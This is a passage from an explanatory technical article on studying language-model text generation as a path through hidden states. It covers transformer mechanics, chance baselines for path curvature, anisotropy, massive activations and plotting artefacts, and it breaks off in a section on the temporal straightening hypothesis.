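# Text Generation as a Path Through a Language Model's Hidden States

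## What a path through hidden states is

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, adds one token to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. In doing so, it turns each token into long vectors of numbers, called hidden states. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so the hidden states form a path of points as the text grows. Since about 2023, researchers have studied text generation as movement along this path, asking how sharply it bends, how far ahead they can predict it, how many dimensions it fills, and whether its shape differs between right and wrong answers.

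The idea is older than today's models. In 1991 Elman plotted sentences as paths through the hidden units of a small recurrent network, and in *Language as a dynamical system* (1995) he described language as the behaviour of a system moving through a space of states. In early 2023 two posts on "semiotic physics", an attempt to treat GPT models as a kind of physics of signs, used the same vocabulary for tokens instead of hidden states. Jan K called each token a state and the token sequence a trajectory, while *a note on semiotic physics* treated the whole growing text as the state.

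### One sentence through a transformer

Almost every large language model today is a transformer, a network design from 2017. Suppose a transformer has to continue the text "The train left the". A tokenizer splits the text into four tokens, one per word, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is easy to inspect, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a learned vector for each token number, with 1,024 entries in GPT-2 medium, and adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. These sums are the hidden states before the first layer.

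A stack of layers then rewrites the four vectors, 24 times over in GPT-2 medium. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, every position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the final "the" with the keys of "The", "train", "left" and of "the" itself, and a function called softmax turns the four match scores into weights that add up to one. The final "the" then receives the four values, each multiplied by its weight, as a sum. For position i the output is

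Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where j runs over the positions up to and including i, and d is the length of a query. Several such attention heads work side by side. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) sets out how the layer joins them: it strings their outputs together, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds that to the vector that came in. The feed-forward part is a small network that handles each position on its own, and the layer adds its output as well.

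Because j never exceeds i, the processing of "left" can depend on "train", but not the other way around. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so an earlier word can affect the processing of a later one only through attention, as Jaca, Török and Benedek point out in *Chaos in reason* (2026).

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and compares it with a learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "station" gets 60% and "platform" 20%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives "station". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five gives "platform". A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. Low values concentrate the probability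 on the most probable tokens, and greedy decoding is usually called temperature zero.

The chosen token joins the text, and the whole computation runs again on five tokens. *Position* (2026) describes this loop as a system with three parts: a fixed transformer that maps a context to a distribution, a decoding rule that maps the distribution to a token, and a context manager that selects the text the transformer gets at the next step. Since the transformer's weights don't change during generation, anything that does change must be in the text or in quantities computed from it.

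### Rows and columns

Every pair of a layer and a position has its own hidden state, and the whole set makes a grid. For a toy model with three layers, after it has added "station", the grid looks like this, with h(layer, position) for each hidden state:

| | The | train | left | the | station |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) | h(3,4) | h(3,5) |
| Layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) | h(2,5) |
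| Layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) |

A row is a token-axis path, which follows one layer as the text grows. A column is a layer-axis path, which follows one token through the layers in a single computation. Jaca, Török and Benedek call these paths horizontal and vertical. A row gets longer with every token, and the same weights produce each new entry, while a column has a fixed length and each step up it uses a different layer's weights.

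A step vector is the difference between two successive states on a path, and the angle between successive step vectors is the usual measure of curvature. Many papers call the step vector a velocity, which causes some confusion. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) uses the word for the step from one token to the next, whereas *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) uses it for the change between successive stages inside the layer stack. Results about steps between tokens do not carry over to steps through the layers, or the reverse, as *Lines of Thought*, a study first posted in 2024, illustrates.

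### What a layer-axis result looks like

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran several thousand of them through GPT-2 medium. For each chunk they kept only the last token's hidden states, which are 24 points, one after each layer, and treated the layer number as time.

The columns formed a tight bundle, with unrelated chunks following nearly the same route and differing from it by fairly small amounts. To see how many dimensions the bundle needed, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the K directions along which the points varied most after each layer, then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the true ones. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the divergence was about a tenth of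 what unrelated inputs gave. The important directions rotate from layer to layer, though, so the same 256 can't be used for every layer. They describe the bundle as lying on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions.

They then tried to replace the layers with a formula. It takes a token's position after one layer, rotates and stretches it as the whole bundle does, and adds random noise. A linear classifier separated the extrapolated points from the real ones with 46% to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2's layers are deterministic, so the noise stands for whatever the linear formula misses. Its variance grows by about a fifth per layer, but it depends only on the layer where the extrapolation ends. Extrapolating to a given layer from one layer back therefore misses by about as much as extrapolating from several layers back, whereas a drifting particle's position becomes less certain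 the longer it goes unobserved. The formula is best read as a compact description of the bundle and is probably a poor guide to the mechanism.

In comparison runs, random tokens from the vocabulary followed a route close to that of *Walden*, though a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart at every layer. In a GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values, the paths became straight, nearly parallel lines, and the formula failed. When the researchers reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stayed near their layer-12 positions. So training creates the bundle, and sensible input is hardly necessary for it. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models showed the same pattern, except in the last layer of Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models. Sarfati and colleagues leave the reason for this exception open.

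None of this describes how a text develops from token to token. Each column ends in one next-token prediction, and the study never has the model generate a second token. The chunks are separate prompts, so nothing in the data connects the column of one token to the column of the next. Even with complete knowledge of the bundle, we couldn't infer whether a row bends, wanders or circles back on itself. The route is also much the same for Thoreau and for gibberish, and Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning lies in each column's small departure from the common route. The columns do constrain the rows in a modest way, because every point in a row is also a point in some column. If all columns pass through a small region at layer 20, a row at layer 20 has to stay in that region too.

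### State, phase space and attractor

The vocabulary of paths comes from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change by a rule. A system's state is everything one must know about it at one moment to work out what happens next by the rule. A swinging pendulum's state consists of its angle and velocity, since the angle alone doesn't determine which way it is moving. The space of all possible states is called the phase space, and the system's history is a path in it. When time runs in steps, the rule has the form xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), where xₜ is the state at step t.

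A standard example is the logistic map, xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ (1 − xₜ), where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a constant. With r = 2.5 and a start at 0.2, x moves to 0.4, then to 0.6, and stays there. If x starts at 0.9, it also approaches 0.6. The value 0.6 is an attractor, which is a set of states (here a single one) that nearby paths approach and then stay near. An attractor can also be a cycle. With r = 3.2, x ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and for larger r the map can become chaotic.

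Fernando and Guitchounts looked for something like this along the layer axis. They recorded the last token's column in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 text samples, projected the columns into a plane, moved the state at a chosen layer to another point in that plane, and let the remaining layers run. States displaced at the first layer or at layer 7 moved back toward where they had been, while states displaced at later layers moved systematically to other places. The researchers call the result preliminary and the behaviour "attractor-like". They are right to be cautious, because an attractor belongs to one rule applied repeatedly, and a column passes through each layer only once, each with its own weights. A row is the more natural place to look for attractors, because the same network runs at every step.

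### Why one hidden state is not the full state

A row is not a path through phase space, because its points are not states in the pendulum's sense: h(3,4) does not determine h(3,5). The vector h(3,4) fixes the probabilities of "station" and "platform", but the next hidden state depends on which of them the decoding rule picks. Even with the token known, the model builds h(3,5) by attention over the lower-layer states of all earlier positions, which h(3,4) alone does not provide. Two long passages can both reach a point where a full stop is almost certain, and their last vectors may then be very similar even though the sentences that follow are unrelated.

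What does settle the next step is the whole visible context. Write cₜ for the tokens the model can see at step t, and C for the most it can see at once. One step of generation is then:

1. pₜ = M(cₜ): the transformer M turns the context into next-token probabilities.
2. xₜ₊₁ = D(pₜ): the decoding rule D picks a token.
3. cₜ₊₁ = the last C tokens of cₜ followed by xₜ₊₁: the new token goes on the end and, once the window is full, the oldest one drops out.

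The context cₜ is the full state. Under greedy decoding it fixes cₜ₊₁, while under sampling it fixes only the probability of each possible cₜ₊₁. This is the view in *a note on semiotic physics*, which compares the growing text to the tape of a Turing machine. Jan K instead uses the single token as the state, which keeps the notation simple, but the next step then depends on the entire trajectory and not just the current state. GPT-2's context window holds 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible full contexts has more than 4,800 digits. Because that number is finite, greedy generation that never stopped would eventually return to an earlier context and repeat itself exactly from there.

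*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies the same update rule in a setting where every part of it is visible. It trains tiny transformers, the smallest with 8,304 parameters, on sequences from the logistic map and similar systems, then runs them on their own output. Each output is one number between 0 and 1, but with a context of C outputs, the state is the last C numbers, and the paper calls the update a "delay-state map". The paper applies the textbook stability formulas for one-variable maps only to models with C = 1, because with a longer context the process is not a one-variable map, even if a plot of its outputs resembles one. Likewise, a plot of a language model's hidden states may show only part of the state that determines the next step.

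Jaca, Török and Benedek write the rule for hidden states instead of tokens. The model takes a window of the most recent hidden states as input, and each step drops the oldest state and adds a new one. Strictly, the window would have to hold the states of every layer, because attention at layer 3, for example, uses the states that layer 2 produced. Tokens are a more compact record, since with fixed weights they determine everything else in the grid.

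A delay system is one whose next step depends on a stretch of its past. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, the temperature at the shower head depends on how someone set the tap ten seconds ago, so predicting it requires knowing the temperature of all the water in the pipe. By contrast, *Time Delay System for Sequence Modeling* (2026) describes the usual assumption for recurrent networks, the kind Elman used, as being that the current hidden state depends only on the current input and the previous hidden state. The paper argues for adding an explicit delay because words can affect the text long after they appear. In Elman's plots of hidden units, each point and the next word together determined the next point. Plots of transformer hidden states look the same, but a point and the next word are not enough to determine the next point.

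A standard way to repair this is to stack the remembered outputs into one long vector, which always turns a rule with a finite memory into an ordinary state-by-state rule. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes this method and interprets attention as a way of choosing which past values to stack. It also cites Takens' theorem, by which a series of delayed measurements of a single quantity can recover the state of a smooth deterministic system on an attractor. Sampled text is neither smooth nor deterministic, so the theorem suggests that stacking may work here but doesn't guarantee it. Jaca, Török and Benedek compare windows of 16 successive hidden states because single states followed the meaning of the text poorly, and they report similar results with windows of 8 or 32.

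They also tested how far back the state reaches. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they made tiny random changes to the prompt's vectors, generated greedily, and restricted attention to the last w tokens. With w = 1, the changes never altered a later token. With intermediate windows, the altered prompt could slide out of reach while the generated text was still identical, and the paths then never diverged. With windows long enough to keep the prompt within reach, the paths diverged after a delay. Text may affect what the model writes many tokens later, but only while the model can still reach it.

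### How researchers record a path

Recording a row takes two passes. In Anderson's procedure, the model first writes its answer to a prompt with greedy decoding, up to 512 tokens in his experiments. The researcher then feeds the prompt and answer together through the model and stores the chosen layer's hidden state at each position. For an answer of T tokens, the path starts at the state of the last prompt token, which Anderson calls h₀, and continues through h₁ to h_T, with one state per generated token.

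The second pass recovers the hidden states from the first because attention only reaches backward. Adding later tokens cannot change the state of an earlier one, so apart from rounding error each position gets the same vector it had during generation. The second pass takes much less time than generation because the model can process all positions at once. Storage is the larger burden, since a 512-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 4,096 two-byte numbers per state, takes about 4 megabytes at one layer and over 130 for all 32. This helps explain why many studies keep a single layer.

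In Anderson's indexing, the state h₀ produces the first word of the answer, and h₁ is the state after the model has processed that word. The state that predicts a word is therefore one step before the state at that word, which matters when matching states to words.

Much of this work records chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Asking for these steps improves results on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. The full state may explain why, since a partial result becomes part of the context once the model writes it down, and every later position can use it. Chain of thought also gives researchers long paths that naturally start at the end of the question and finish at the answer. Anderson collected over 25,000 chains of thought on problems from law, science, mathematics and programming, and had the model announce its result with a fixed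 word such as "Final:" so that he could separate the reasoning from the answer.

### Choices that change the result

Two studies can record the same text from the same model and still report different shapes, depending largely on which layer they record. Jaca, Török and Benedek found that first-layer states looked like random vectors, except that a repeated token landed on the same point each time, because at that depth a state is still close to the token's fixed starting vector. At the last layer, the states of the same texts fell into structured groups. Studies can also differ in what they mean by "the last layer". Sarfati and colleagues record states before the rescaling that precedes the vocabulary scores, so a study that records them afterward measures a different vector.

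Some researchers follow single tokens and others follow sentences, either by averaging the hidden states within each sentence or by passing the finished sentence to a separate encoder model. Jaca, Török and Benedek compared hidden states with vectors from such an encoder on pairs of texts that began almost identically. The distance between hidden states jumped, typically at the first token where the texts differed, while the distance between encoder vectors rose gradually. The gradual rise comes at least partly from the averaging. Encoder vectors depend only on the visible words, so a path made of them contains nothing about the generating model beyond what its text shows.

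Greedy decoding gives one path per prompt, which makes paths easy to compare, but most people don't use these models that way. Sampling gives a different path on every run because each draw adds randomness from outside the network. When Jaca, Török and Benedek switched from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 0.6, the regularity they had measured at the last layer broke down, while the first layer hardly changed. They made this comparison on only one model, so the size of the effect in other models is unknown.

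The last choice is whether to trace the path over text the model wrote or text it was given. When a model reads a passage of *Walden*, Thoreau has chosen every token, so the path shows how the model responds to outside input. The model's predictions never feed back into its input, so the path cannot show loops, drift or attractors in generation. When the model generates text, each token it produces becomes its next input, and any error becomes part of the context for all later tokens. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* trains transformers on true histories but tests them on their own predictions, and a small error on each step does not guarantee the right behaviour over a long run.

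## How random paths look under the same measurements

To interpret a measured bend in a hidden-state path, we need to know how much a random path would bend. Intuition from three dimensions is a poor guide, because random paths in thousands of dimensions have very regular shapes. We can derive most of the values expected by chance in a few lines of algebra.

### Steps and turning angles

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

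cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The step vector into state hₜ is Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and the path's turning angle at hₜ is the angle between Δₜ and Δₜ₊₁, whose cosine is cos(Δₜ, Δₜ₊₁). At 0° the path goes straight on, and at 180° it doubles back. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) uses this definition along the layer axis, and the definition works the same way along the token axis.

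Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives that their cosine averages 0 with a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 384 dimensions, the angle typically deviates from 90° by 2.9°, according to *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026). In 4,096 dimensions, the typical deviation is below 1°. These figures assume that the directions' variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. If nearly all of it lies in 30 dimensions, the typical deviation is about 10°, as in a 30-dimensional space.

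In a random walk, each step is independent of the one before it. Successive steps point in random directions, so the expected cosine between them is 0 and the turning angle is 90°.

Now suppose the states themselves are independent, as if someone drew each one from the same cloud of points without looking at the one before. Measure the states from the centre of the cloud, and let S be their average squared length. The dot product of two successive steps is

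(hₜ − hₜ₋₁) · (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) = hₜ·hₜ₊₁ − hₜ·hₜ − hₜ₋₁·hₜ₊₁ + hₜ₋₁·hₜ.

Three of the four terms pair different states and average zero, which leaves −S. The average squared length of a step is 2S, so the cosine is −S/2S = −1/2, an angle of 120°. The minus sign arises because hₜ is the end of one step and the start of the next. Geometrically, independent points in many dimensions lie at nearly equal distances from each other, so any three form a nearly equilateral triangle, and a path along two of its sides turns by about 120° at the corner.

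A process in which each state keeps a fraction r of the last one and adds fresh noise falls between these two cases. Neighbouring states have correlation r, and states two apart have correlation r². The dot product of successive steps is then −S(1 − r)², the squared step length is 2S(1 − r), and the cosine between successive steps is −(1 − r)/2. The cosine for token-axis paths in real models is about −0.4, which matches this formula at r = 0.2.

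No value of r makes the cosine between successive steps positive. A positive cosine requires momentum, meaning that each step repeats a fraction γ of the previous one. The cosine is then γ.

| Path | Cosine between successive steps | Turning angle | Distance between its ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent points | −0.5 | 120° | same as after one step |
| Neighbours correlate by r (0 to 1) | −(1 − r)/2 | 90° to 120° | levels off |
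| Random walk | 0 | 90° | grows as √n after n steps |
| Random walk with momentum γ | γ | below 90° | grows as √n in the long run |
| Straight line | 1 | 0° | grows as n |

The last column matters for another common measure, the length of a path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. With n steps of equal length, this ratio is about √n for a random walk and about n for independent points.

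Di Sipio and colleagues used both measures on twelve models. They took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences, followed it through the layers, and built comparison paths with the same step lengths but random directions. In the large version of BERT, 527 of 2,300 angles were below 80° and 106 were above 100°, while the comparison paths had none in either range. In the smaller BERT, the length ratio was 5.29, against 3.42 for the comparison paths. A 12-step random walk should give a ratio of about √12 = 3.46, close to the comparison value.

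These results rule out a random walk with evenly spread directions but little else, because scattered points also produce sharp angles and high ratios (up to 12 in the smaller BERT). The random directions also filled all dimensions equally. If the model's steps lay mostly within 30 dimensions, about a third of the angles would fall outside 80° to 100° by chance. So the counts only weakly support the paper's larger claim, that tokens travel through a curved space much as light does near the sun.

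Some studies use a geometric formula for curvature instead of the angle. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute curvature from a step Δₜ and the difference between it and the next step, Δₜ₊₁ − Δₜ. Their expression reduces to |Δₜ₊₁| sin θ / |Δₜ|², where θ is the turning angle. For steps of equal length s, a random walk gives 1/s, the maximum, and independent points give 0.87/s, while turns of 60° and 120° give the same curvature. The curvature also halves when every state doubles in length, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as scale-invariant.

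### Similar neighbours on a rough path

Neighbouring hidden states can have a high cosine even when the path is not smooth, although researchers sometimes take a high cosine as a sign that it is. For example, suppose every state is the same long vector m plus a little independent noise, where m has a squared length of 99 and the noise has a squared length of 1. The cosine between neighbouring states is then 99/100 = 0.99. But m cancels when we subtract one state from the next, so the steps are pure noise and the cosine between consecutive steps is −1/2. States 500 tokens apart also have a cosine of 0.99, so comparing neighbours with distant states would show that the high cosine is not evidence of smoothness.

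A path can also be rough from token to token while drifting slowly over sentences. If we add a slow random walk to the example, with steps of squared length 0.02, the cosine between successive token steps hardly changes, at −0.495. But the slow part has moved about as far as the typical length of the noise after 50 tokens, and more than four times as far after 1,000. If we average the states over blocks of 50 tokens, the noise mostly cancels, and the cosine between successive block steps is about +0.2. These cosines correspond to turns of about 120° at each token and less than 80° at each block.

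Much of this positive value comes from the averaging. Steps taken inside a block count toward both the move into that block and the move out of it, so a random walk averaged over long blocks gives a cosine of +0.25. A path of sentence averages therefore suggests momentum only if its cosine is above 0.25. Averages of independent points still give −0.5.

### States that share a direction

The constant vector m has a counterpart in real models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between the hidden states of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. This crowding of states into similar directions is called anisotropy. If random words average 0.99, then a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word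 means their states are less similar than those of two random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-word average from each measurement.

More recent work traces most of the effect to a common offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the states of each vocabulary token and finds the centre of these averages. Between the first and last layers, the centre's distance from the origin rises from 35 to 379 in GPT-2, while in Gemma-2 it starts at 25 and reaches 424. In GPT-2, the token averages lie about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. By the same arithmetic as in the example with m, these ratios give cosines of 0.61 and 0.92 between unrelated tokens, close to Ethayarajh's 2019 figures.

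The offset varies so much between models that no single threshold for "similar" can work across them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between the final states of different prompts of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. The offset is even larger in Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between Mamba's final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics.

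### When one coordinate dominates

Sometimes the common offset lies almost entirely in a few coordinates. For example, two unrelated states with 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1 each have a squared length of 1,000, and their cosine is about 0. If both have one more coordinate with the value 100, the cosine rises to 10,000/11,000 = 0.91, while the distance between them stays at about 45. If only one has the large value, the distance rises to 110, and that coordinate supplies 83% of the squared distance.

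In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this pattern in the transformers of the time. They split the cosines of 500,000 token pairs into contributions from each of the 768 coordinates. In two layers of XLNet, one coordinate supplied over 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The large coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. When one coordinate was removed from BERT's layer 11, cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the last layers barely changed the models' predictions. A cosine can therefore depend mainly on coordinates that the model hardly uses at that depth.

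Outlier coordinates also shift the chance values for turning angles. If one coordinate dominates every step, the path runs back and forth almost along a line, and each turn is close to either 0° or 180°. When the points are independent, the middle of three consecutive values is the highest or lowest two-thirds of the time, so the path reverses that often and the average cosine is −1/3 instead of −1/2. An average of −0.35 on raw hidden states could therefore reflect partial smoothness or just one large coordinate.

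Several treatments deal with such coordinates, and they do different things:

- Centring subtracts the average state. It works well against a constant offset. In Pythia-160m, for example, it reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002, as *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports. A constant cancels from every step vector anyway, so centring has no effect on turning angles.
- Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which helps against coordinates that vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers, whereas centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.
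- Dropping the largest coordinates or directions is simple, but the result can depend heavily on how many the researcher drops.
- Whitening rotates the data to uncorrelated directions and scales all of them to equal variance. It removes outliers along any direction, but it also amplifies directions that held almost nothing.

The statistics used for whitening have to come from a much larger collection of other text. If a path has fewer states than dimensions, say 512 states in 4,096 dimensions, whitening it with its own statistics normally places all its points at exactly equal distances from each other. Every such path then has a step cosine of −1/2, whatever its original shape.

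Jiang and colleagues instead weight the hidden states by the matrix that turns them into vocabulary scores, so the difference between two states is measured by how much it changes those scores. This fits the finding that large coordinates may matter little for predictions, but it captures only what the state contributes to the next token, not information that the model stores for later ones.

### Massive activations

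A few individual values are far larger still. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a value of 2,622 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B whose median magnitude was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median. In this model, massive activations occur in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and stay nearly constant from layer 2 to layer 30. Outlier coordinates, by contrast, are large at most tokens. Sun and colleagues found ten of these in the same model, and neither of the two coordinates with massive activations was among them.

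When Sun and colleagues set the four largest values to zero, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy did not change when they replaced the values with their averages. The model therefore needs these massive activations, but they are constants that carry no information about the particular text, so a researcher can ignore them when measuring a path. The drop in accuracy doesn't contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, who removed coordinates only in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

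Leaving massive activations in the path distorts it badly. At the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B, the path jumps far out along two coordinates and returns at the next token. The two steps are nearly opposite, so the turning angle is close to 180°, and both are much longer than the steps around them. A plot of almost any text would show a sharp turn at the end of the first sentence. Anderson's procedure starts the path at the last prompt token, which excludes the massive activations at the starting token, but in Mistral-7B they also appear at commas, full stops and words such as "and".

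Most newer models also have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran about 19.5 million tokens of text through 24 open models released since then, and 20 of them met Sun and colleagues' criterion. The largest value was 696,320, in Gemma-3-27b-it, while Qwen3.5-0.8B peaked near 122. Models with similar numbers of parameters differed by orders of magnitude, so size explains little of this difference. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the hidden states rather than in an intermediate quantity.

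The number of dimensions a path seems to fill depends on how hidden-state values change across the model's layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions can hold 50% to 90% of the variance in models with very large values in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose values grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of directions.

Recent studies have also looked for the cause of these large values. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block switches them on. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to remove them by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the large values formed again there. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites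 a model with 1.4 billion parameters that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by replacing Adam, the standard training algorithm. If that result carries over to large models, the large values are a by-product of how developers train transformers, and future models may not have them.

### Smooth arcs and false clusters in plots

Most published pictures of hidden-state paths use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The picture shows the path along the first two of these directions.

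Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the result of applying PCA to a random walk. They were studying how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to random walks in general. In the limit of many steps and many more dimensions, component k holds a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The walk's position along component k follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. Plotted against each other, the first two components form a smooth arc. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves almost exactly.

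The arc appears because a position on a random walk is a running sum. An early step shifts every later point, so slow variations build up into large displacements while fast ones cancel. The slowest variation that fits into the path is half a wave, going from one extreme to the other, and the first principal component is the direction in which the walk happened to make that movement. If a plotted chain of thought curves from question to answer with 61% of the variance on the first axis, it looks just as a random walk would.

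This result holds only for random paths that wander freely and whose steps use many more directions than the path has steps. If each state keeps only a fraction r of the last, the path stops moving away from its centre after roughly 1/(1 − r²) steps, which is 50 steps for r = 0.99 and about one for r = 0.2. Longer paths of this kind look like a shapeless cloud. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also show that if some directions move more slowly than others, the slow ones dominate the picture after enough steps. The earlier example of a slow random walk under heavy noise would therefore produce an arc after 1,000 tokens, even though its steps nearly reverse at every token.

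Component counts also don't clearly separate real paths from random ones. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into a few tokens, counted how many components account for 99% of a path's variance and compared the result with random walks that had the same step lengths. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real paths needed about 13 components, only 11% to 18% fewer than the random walks. In the largest model, the real paths needed more components than the random walks.

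Two other plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close, but they preserve large distances less well. Both have trouble with points that are all about equally far apart, as independent points in many dimensions are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that tiny changes to 200 equidistant points can produce completely different pictures with either method. The paper also shows that adding the same constant to all squared distances leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant, so a t-SNE plot with two well-separated clusters may come from data whose clusters almost entirely overlap. t-SNE can also hide clusters that do exist. In one test on two clouds of points in 2,000 dimensions, a single extra point could destroy the clusters in the t-SNE plot, while UMAP was less sensitive.

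A random walk looks orderly in PCA, and methods that keep neighbours together, such as UMAP and t-SNE, also tend to draw it as a continuous strand. Agreement between these methods therefore doesn't rule out an artefact, although some studies use it for that purpose. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), for example, repeats its plots with all three.

### Comparison paths a study should report

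The easiest control is to shuffle the order of the states. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) did this with garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong parse. A classifier could tell the paths of these sentences from those of unambiguous versions, but its accuracy dropped to about 56% when it was retrained on shuffled states, so it had depended on their order. Shuffling the states of any path brings the expected step cosine to −1/2, which gives a fixed reference point for roughness. Shuffling the steps is a better test of a claimed arc or direction, because it produces a random walk with the same step lengths and the same two ends.

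*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a coefficient of −0.96 between the smoothness of a path and the predictability of its text. The body of the paper states that the coefficient fell to nearly zero in all of the control tests, but the table gives −0.55 after shuffling, which is still statistically significant. More than half of the association therefore does not depend on the order of the states.

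Comparing a text's path with that of random text shows how much of a pattern depends on meaning. The random text can be made of random tokens, as in the comparison runs of Sarfati and colleagues. Scrambling the words of the original text is a stricter test because it preserves how often each word occurs, and therefore also the repeated tokens that land on the same point in the first layer and form clusters there.

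An untrained model with random weights shows what the architecture produces without learning. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* includes this control, along with a shuffled order of layers. The untrained control matters even more along the token axis, because attention with random weights tends to spread fairly evenly over all earlier tokens. Two neighbouring positions therefore average almost the same inputs, so their states come out similar even without training.

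Finally, the texts in a comparison should have the same length, since many measures change with length alone. Jiang and colleagues score an answer's progress as the distance between the start and end of its path, divided by its number of tokens T. For a random walk, this score falls as 1/√T. If wrong answers are four times as long as right ones, their score is half as large, even if the same random process generated both. Jiang and colleagues find that correct answers have higher scores and interpret this as progress in the reasoning, but that interpretation is safe only for answers of equal length.

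## How sharply the path bends from word to word

If a path is straight, two known points are enough to predict the next one by extending the line. This works poorly when the path turns sharply. The temporal straightening hypothesis holds that a system that has to predict its input will therefore learn to represent that input as a straighter path.

### From video clips to sentences

The hypothesis comes from research on vision. *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (2021) explains that the light reaching the eye changes in ways that are hard to extrapolate. A small movement alters many pixels at once, so a video clip traces a jagged path through the space of pixel values. The same researchers had tested the hypothesis on people in 2019. Observers saw three frames in a row, two of them identical, and reported whether the first or the last was different. The researchers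 converted the success rate for each pair of frames into a perceived distance, then estimated the shape of the perceived path from all the distances. One clip turned by an average of 99° per frame in pixels but only 8° in one observer's perception. Artificial clips that faded from one image into another, and so were straight in pixels, became curved in perception.

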